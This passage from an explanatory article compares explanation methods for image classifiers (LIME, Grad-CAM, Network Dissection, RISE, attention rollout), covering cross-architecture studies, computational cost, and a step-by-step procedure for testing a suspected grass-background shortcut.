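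Access to outputs may also be too limited for LIME to work well. If a service returns only its top label, and that label is "dog" for every altered copy, every superpixel gets a weight of zero, even though probabilities might have revealed strong evidence in the photograph. A service may also charge for each query or limit the number of queries, and one explanation can take a thousand.

LIME can also explain systems with steps that have no useful gradient. Suppose a factory rejects a part if a network's scratch score exceeds 0.7, or if a random forest classifies the part's measurements as unusual. Grad-CAM can explain the scratch score but not the final decision. LIME can hide regions of the photograph and record whether the whole system still rejects the part. But when the rule is known, checking which condition applied, and using Grad-CAM if the scratch score was the cause, may be more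 informative.

The most important scientific reason to choose a perturbation method is that it measures how changing the input affects the output. Grad-CAM instead infers importance from activations and average gradients, and can highlight regions that have no effect on the output. If replacing the grass in a photograph lowers the network's probability for "cow" from 0.90 to 0.20, the replacement caused that drop, regardless of what a heatmap shows.

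A model's output on an altered photograph shows how it handles that photograph, but it may behave differently on ordinary ones. LIME's weights are less direct evidence than these outputs, because they come from a surrogate fitted to many altered copies. Anyone who chooses LIME for direct evidence of the model's behavior should therefore report the outputs for a few simple changes alongside the weights.

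### Global understanding and acting on an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that model-agnostic explanations may not help people understand the whole model. Explanations of different inputs can conflict, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on what else is in the input. For text, they select a small, varied set of explanations, but they say it is unclear how to do this for images.

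LIME's explanations are harder to compare across images than across texts. The word "refund" is the same feature in a thousand emails, but superpixel 14 might be grass in one photograph and a car door in the next. Someone has to look at each explanation to recognize that the highlighted patches all show grass. Network Dissection avoids this problem because it labels the network's units, which stay the same from photograph to photograph. Once a unit is labeled "grass", a program can count how often it is active when the network makes a mistake. The count is only as reliable as the label, and units without labels remain unexplained.

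The LIME developers also concede that user feedback is easier to act on when the inside of a model is accessible. With text, users improved a classifier by removing words that LIME had shown to be misleading. An image network has no such list of inputs, so "grass" cannot simply be deleted. Its developer can change the training photographs, as in the example of the doctors and nurses, which requires being able to retrain the network but not an internal explanation method. A developer who has the weights can also switch off units, although this removes everything else those units respond to. A customer with neither option can only report the problem, avoid the affected images or stop using the service.

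Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that some legal or ethical settings may require exact explanations. This requirement favours the interpretable models they were arguing against. LIME's surrogate is an approximation, and Grad-CAM is exact only for networks with particular final layers.

### Comparing networks with different architectures

Being able to compare models matters most when their architectures differ, because each may have its own customary explanation method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) examined four networks that sort silicon wafer maps into nine classes, eight for defect patterns and one for wafers without a pattern. Two convolutional networks and a transformer, Swin-Tiny, produce grids of features that suit Grad-CAM. The fourth network, ViT-Tiny, is a transformer without such a grid, and the researchers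 explained it with attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all layers to trace how information from each image patch reaches the classifier.

They also applied RISE, a perturbation method, to all four networks. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. The table gives areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better. In the "background fill" columns, the deletion test replaced deleted pixels with the value of the area outside the wafer.

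| Network and its matched method | Matched method, background fill | Random order, background fill | RISE, background fill | Matched method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

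ViT-Tiny's lower score in the first column could come from the network, the explanation method or both, because ViT-Tiny was explained with a different method from the other networks. The score therefore doesn't establish that ViT-Tiny is much easier to explain. Testing more wafers would not separate these causes, because the network and the method always change together. Any comparison that gives each architecture its own method has the same confound.

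One way to separate the effect of the network from that of the method is to use the same method on every network. With RISE, the scores ranged only from 0.091 to 0.130, so most of the gap disappeared. The other way is to use two methods on the same network. Jia and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on ViT-Tiny, about as bad as a random order, while attention rollout scored 0.221. Both results suggest that the gap came mainly from the methods, and the researchers describe their main comparison as one between pairs of models and methods.

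RISE's low scores do not prove that perturbation methods are more faithful, because RISE hides regions with the same fill as the deletion test, which gives it an advantage. Changing the fill to blur also put ResNet18 first in place of ViT-Tiny. On a second dataset, photographs of manufactured products, Grad-CAM did better than RISE on all three networks with feature grids (0.413 against 0.886 for ResNet18), although this part used only one training run per network.

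Grad-CAM also produced blank maps for some wafers, mostly ones without a defect pattern. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients were not zero and that the software had started from the class score. The maps were blank because almost nothing positive remained after the ReLU. A blank map doesn't show an inspector which parts of the wafer supported a "no defect" answer.

Many of the other maps from the two convolutional networks highlighted almost the same corner whatever the wafer looked like. The small images may be partly responsible. For a 64 by 64 pixel image, Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells, too few to trace a scratch, and standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink an image by the same factor. Larger images may therefore reduce the problem, but grid size cannot explain every failure, because Grad-CAM also failed on ViT-Tiny's 16 by 16 grid of patches.

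In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) kept the method the same and varied the network. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny on each of ten sets of 80 ImageNet classes, then selected three of the sets for evaluation. They examined each network at ten stages of training on each selected set, which gave 90 model states with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent.

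Under small changes to the image, Grad-CAM's maps were most stable for ConvNeXt-Tiny and least stable for VGG16, whose maps were also the most concentrated. According to the abstract, the two more complex networks gave more faithful explanations, but that result comes from CRAFT, another method in the study, which groups activations into concepts. Grad-CAM's faithfulness score showed no consistent trend with accuracy on any of the three networks.

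Using Grad-CAM throughout removes the confound in the wafer comparison, but Grad-CAM itself could still cause some of the differences between the networks' maps. For images of the same size, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 normally has four times as many cells as that of the other two networks, which could make its maps more concentrated whatever the network has learned. VGG16's unstable maps could mean that the network itself reacts strongly to small changes, or only that Grad-CAM does when applied to it. Running LIME on the same 90 model states would help distinguish these explanations. If LIME's maps were also least stable for VGG16, the network would be the more likely cause.

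Nishankar and colleagues used the more complete design, running nearly all their methods on every network. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A method that did well on a ResNet may therefore do badly on the network that replaces it, so the user has to repeat the checks after changing the architecture.

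### The cost of explaining 10,000 images

LIME's running time depends on the number of altered copies per image and the network's speed. At 1,000 copies per image, 10,000 images take 10 million forward passes. For the same images, Grad-CAM takes 10,000 forward passes and 10,000 partial backward passes. The last column below shows the average times per image that Nishankar and colleagues measured on one graphics processor, multiplied by the number of images.

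| Method | Work for 10,000 images | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 10,000 forward and 10,000 partial backward passes | 4.4 minutes |
| LIME | 10 million forward passes at 1,000 copies each | 4.1 hours |
| Network Dissection | one forward pass for each image in its labelled collection, per network | not measured in this study |

LIME took about 56 times as long as Grad-CAM, although the number of passes would suggest hundreds of times as long. A graphics processor can run many altered copies at once, and the study does not report how many copies LIME used, so 1,000 copies may take longer. Hardware also makes a large difference. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues reported about ten minutes for each explanation of an Inception network. At that speed, 10,000 images would take about 69 days.

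Network Dissection takes the same amount of computation however many predictions the user wants to understand. With Broden, it takes a little over 60,000 forward passes per network, plus the work of comparing units with concepts. If Broden does not fit the task, preparing a suitable dataset takes more effort than the computation. For example, a hospital that wants to dissect an X-ray network needs X-rays on which specialists have outlined ribs, tubes and abnormalities.

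*HiPe*, a method described in *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026), reduces the number of passes that perturbation needs by hiding large areas first and then examining only the important ones in more detail. Hiding each 14-pixel square of a 224-pixel image in turn takes 256 passes. Starting with 16 blocks and dividing only the three most important into 16 squares each takes 16 + 48 = 64. However, this approach may skip a block that contains relevant evidence, because hiding the block may have little effect if the same evidence also appears elsewhere in the image.

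The simplest way to reduce LIME's computation is to explain fewer images. With 1,000 altered copies per photograph, LIME needs 40,000 passes through the network to explain 40 photographs. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* recommends methods like Grad-CAM as a convenient first diagnostic, and these can help choose which photographs to explain with LIME.

### A procedure for a suspected background shortcut

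Suppose a network often labels horses as cows, and its developers suspect that grass raises its score for "cow". They can test this in five steps, starting with the quickest. First, they should set aside some photographs for the later tests and write down what result would count against the suspicion.

**Step 1: Grad-CAM on many errors.** The developers make "cow" maps for several hundred horses misclassified as cows, and for a similar number of correctly classified cows and horses on grass. For each map, they calculate the enrichment score from the chest X-ray study, using the background as the region. Scores well above 1 for the errors and lower for the correct predictions support the suspicion. If the maps highlight a watermark or a fence instead, the developers should investigate that. If the maps are blank or look the same for every photograph, they should check the layer and the values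 before the ReLU, and rely on the later steps.

Maps that highlight the horse weaken the suspicion but don't rule it out, because Grad-CAM can be wrong. If the errors occur mostly on grass, the edited-image test is still worth doing. If they are equally common on sand and roads, and the maps highlight the horse, the developers can reasonably stop testing the background and check whether the network is confusing the animals themselves.

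**Step 2: LIME on selected cases.** About 40 photographs are enough, including some where Grad-CAM highlighted the grass, some where it highlighted the horse and some where the map was unclear. Choosing only the most striking maps would make the two methods appear to agree more than they do. With 1,000 altered copies of each photograph, two ways of filling hidden regions and three random seeds, this takes 240,000 forward passes. The developers should check that LIME's segmentation puts the grass and the horse in separate regions.

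If grass has a clearly positive LIME weight for "cow" under both fills and all three seeds, the suspicion is strong enough to test directly. If another region matters more, the next test should change that region. If the LIME weights depend on the fill, or the surrogate fits badly, the LIME result is inconclusive, and the developers should disregard it and move on to the edited images. Someone without access to the network's weights can start the procedure with LIME, choosing cases by their labels and backgrounds instead of by Grad-CAM maps.

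**Step 3: edit the background.** This is the decisive test, because it changes the suspected cause and leaves the horse as it was. The developers take 100 new photographs of horses on grass and make two edited versions of each. One replaces the grass with sand, and the other replaces it with different grass. The second version is a control for traces of the editing, such as unnatural edges around the legs. The results might look like this:

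| Version | Horses labelled "cow" |
|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 100 |
| Different grass | 29 of 100 |
| Sand | 8 of 100 |

Editing alone changed almost nothing, while replacing grass with sand led to 21 fewer errors than the control. Suppose 23 photographs went from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong. If the choice of background made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 trials. The reverse edit, putting horses from sandy places onto grass, should then increase the errors.

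If the error rates on the sand and grass versions are both close to the original's, and the test is large enough to detect an effect that would matter, grass is not causing many of these errors and the developers can stop investigating it. If both rates differ greatly from the original's, the editing itself is affecting the network, and the developers need cleaner edits or real photographs of similar horses in both settings. If sand reduces the errors but a paved road does not, the cause may be something narrower than "background", such as the colour green or a horizon.

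A user who can see only the network's outputs has to stop here, but already has the most important answer. The network's developers can then investigate which units encode the shortcut.

**Step 4: Labelling the units.** Network Dissection shows which units in the last convolutional layer match grass. The developers should choose units by these labels before measuring any effect on "cow", and check that the units are active on the misclassified horses. If no unit matches grass, the concept may be spread over several units or missing from the labelled collection. A learned combination of units or a method with a larger vocabulary may find it. If neither does, the developers should stop examining the units, but the edited-image result still stands.

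In step 5, the developers switch off the chosen units by setting them to zero, then run the original photographs again. As a control, they switch off the same number of randomly chosen units with similar activity. If the errors fall from 30 to 14 with the grass units off, but only to 28 with the random units off, the grass units carry part of the shortcut. The developers should also check that the network still recognises cows, because switching off the units might just have made it less likely to answer "cow" for any photograph.

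If removing the random units has as much effect as removing the grass units, the effect is not specific to the grass units, and the developers have not identified the cause from the labels. If removing the grass units has no effect, other units may carry the same information. In both cases, the effect of editing the backgrounds still holds, because the developers measured it on the whole network. To repair the network, they can add photographs of cows on other backgrounds and horses on grass to the training data, retrain the network, and repeat the third step with photographs they have not used before.
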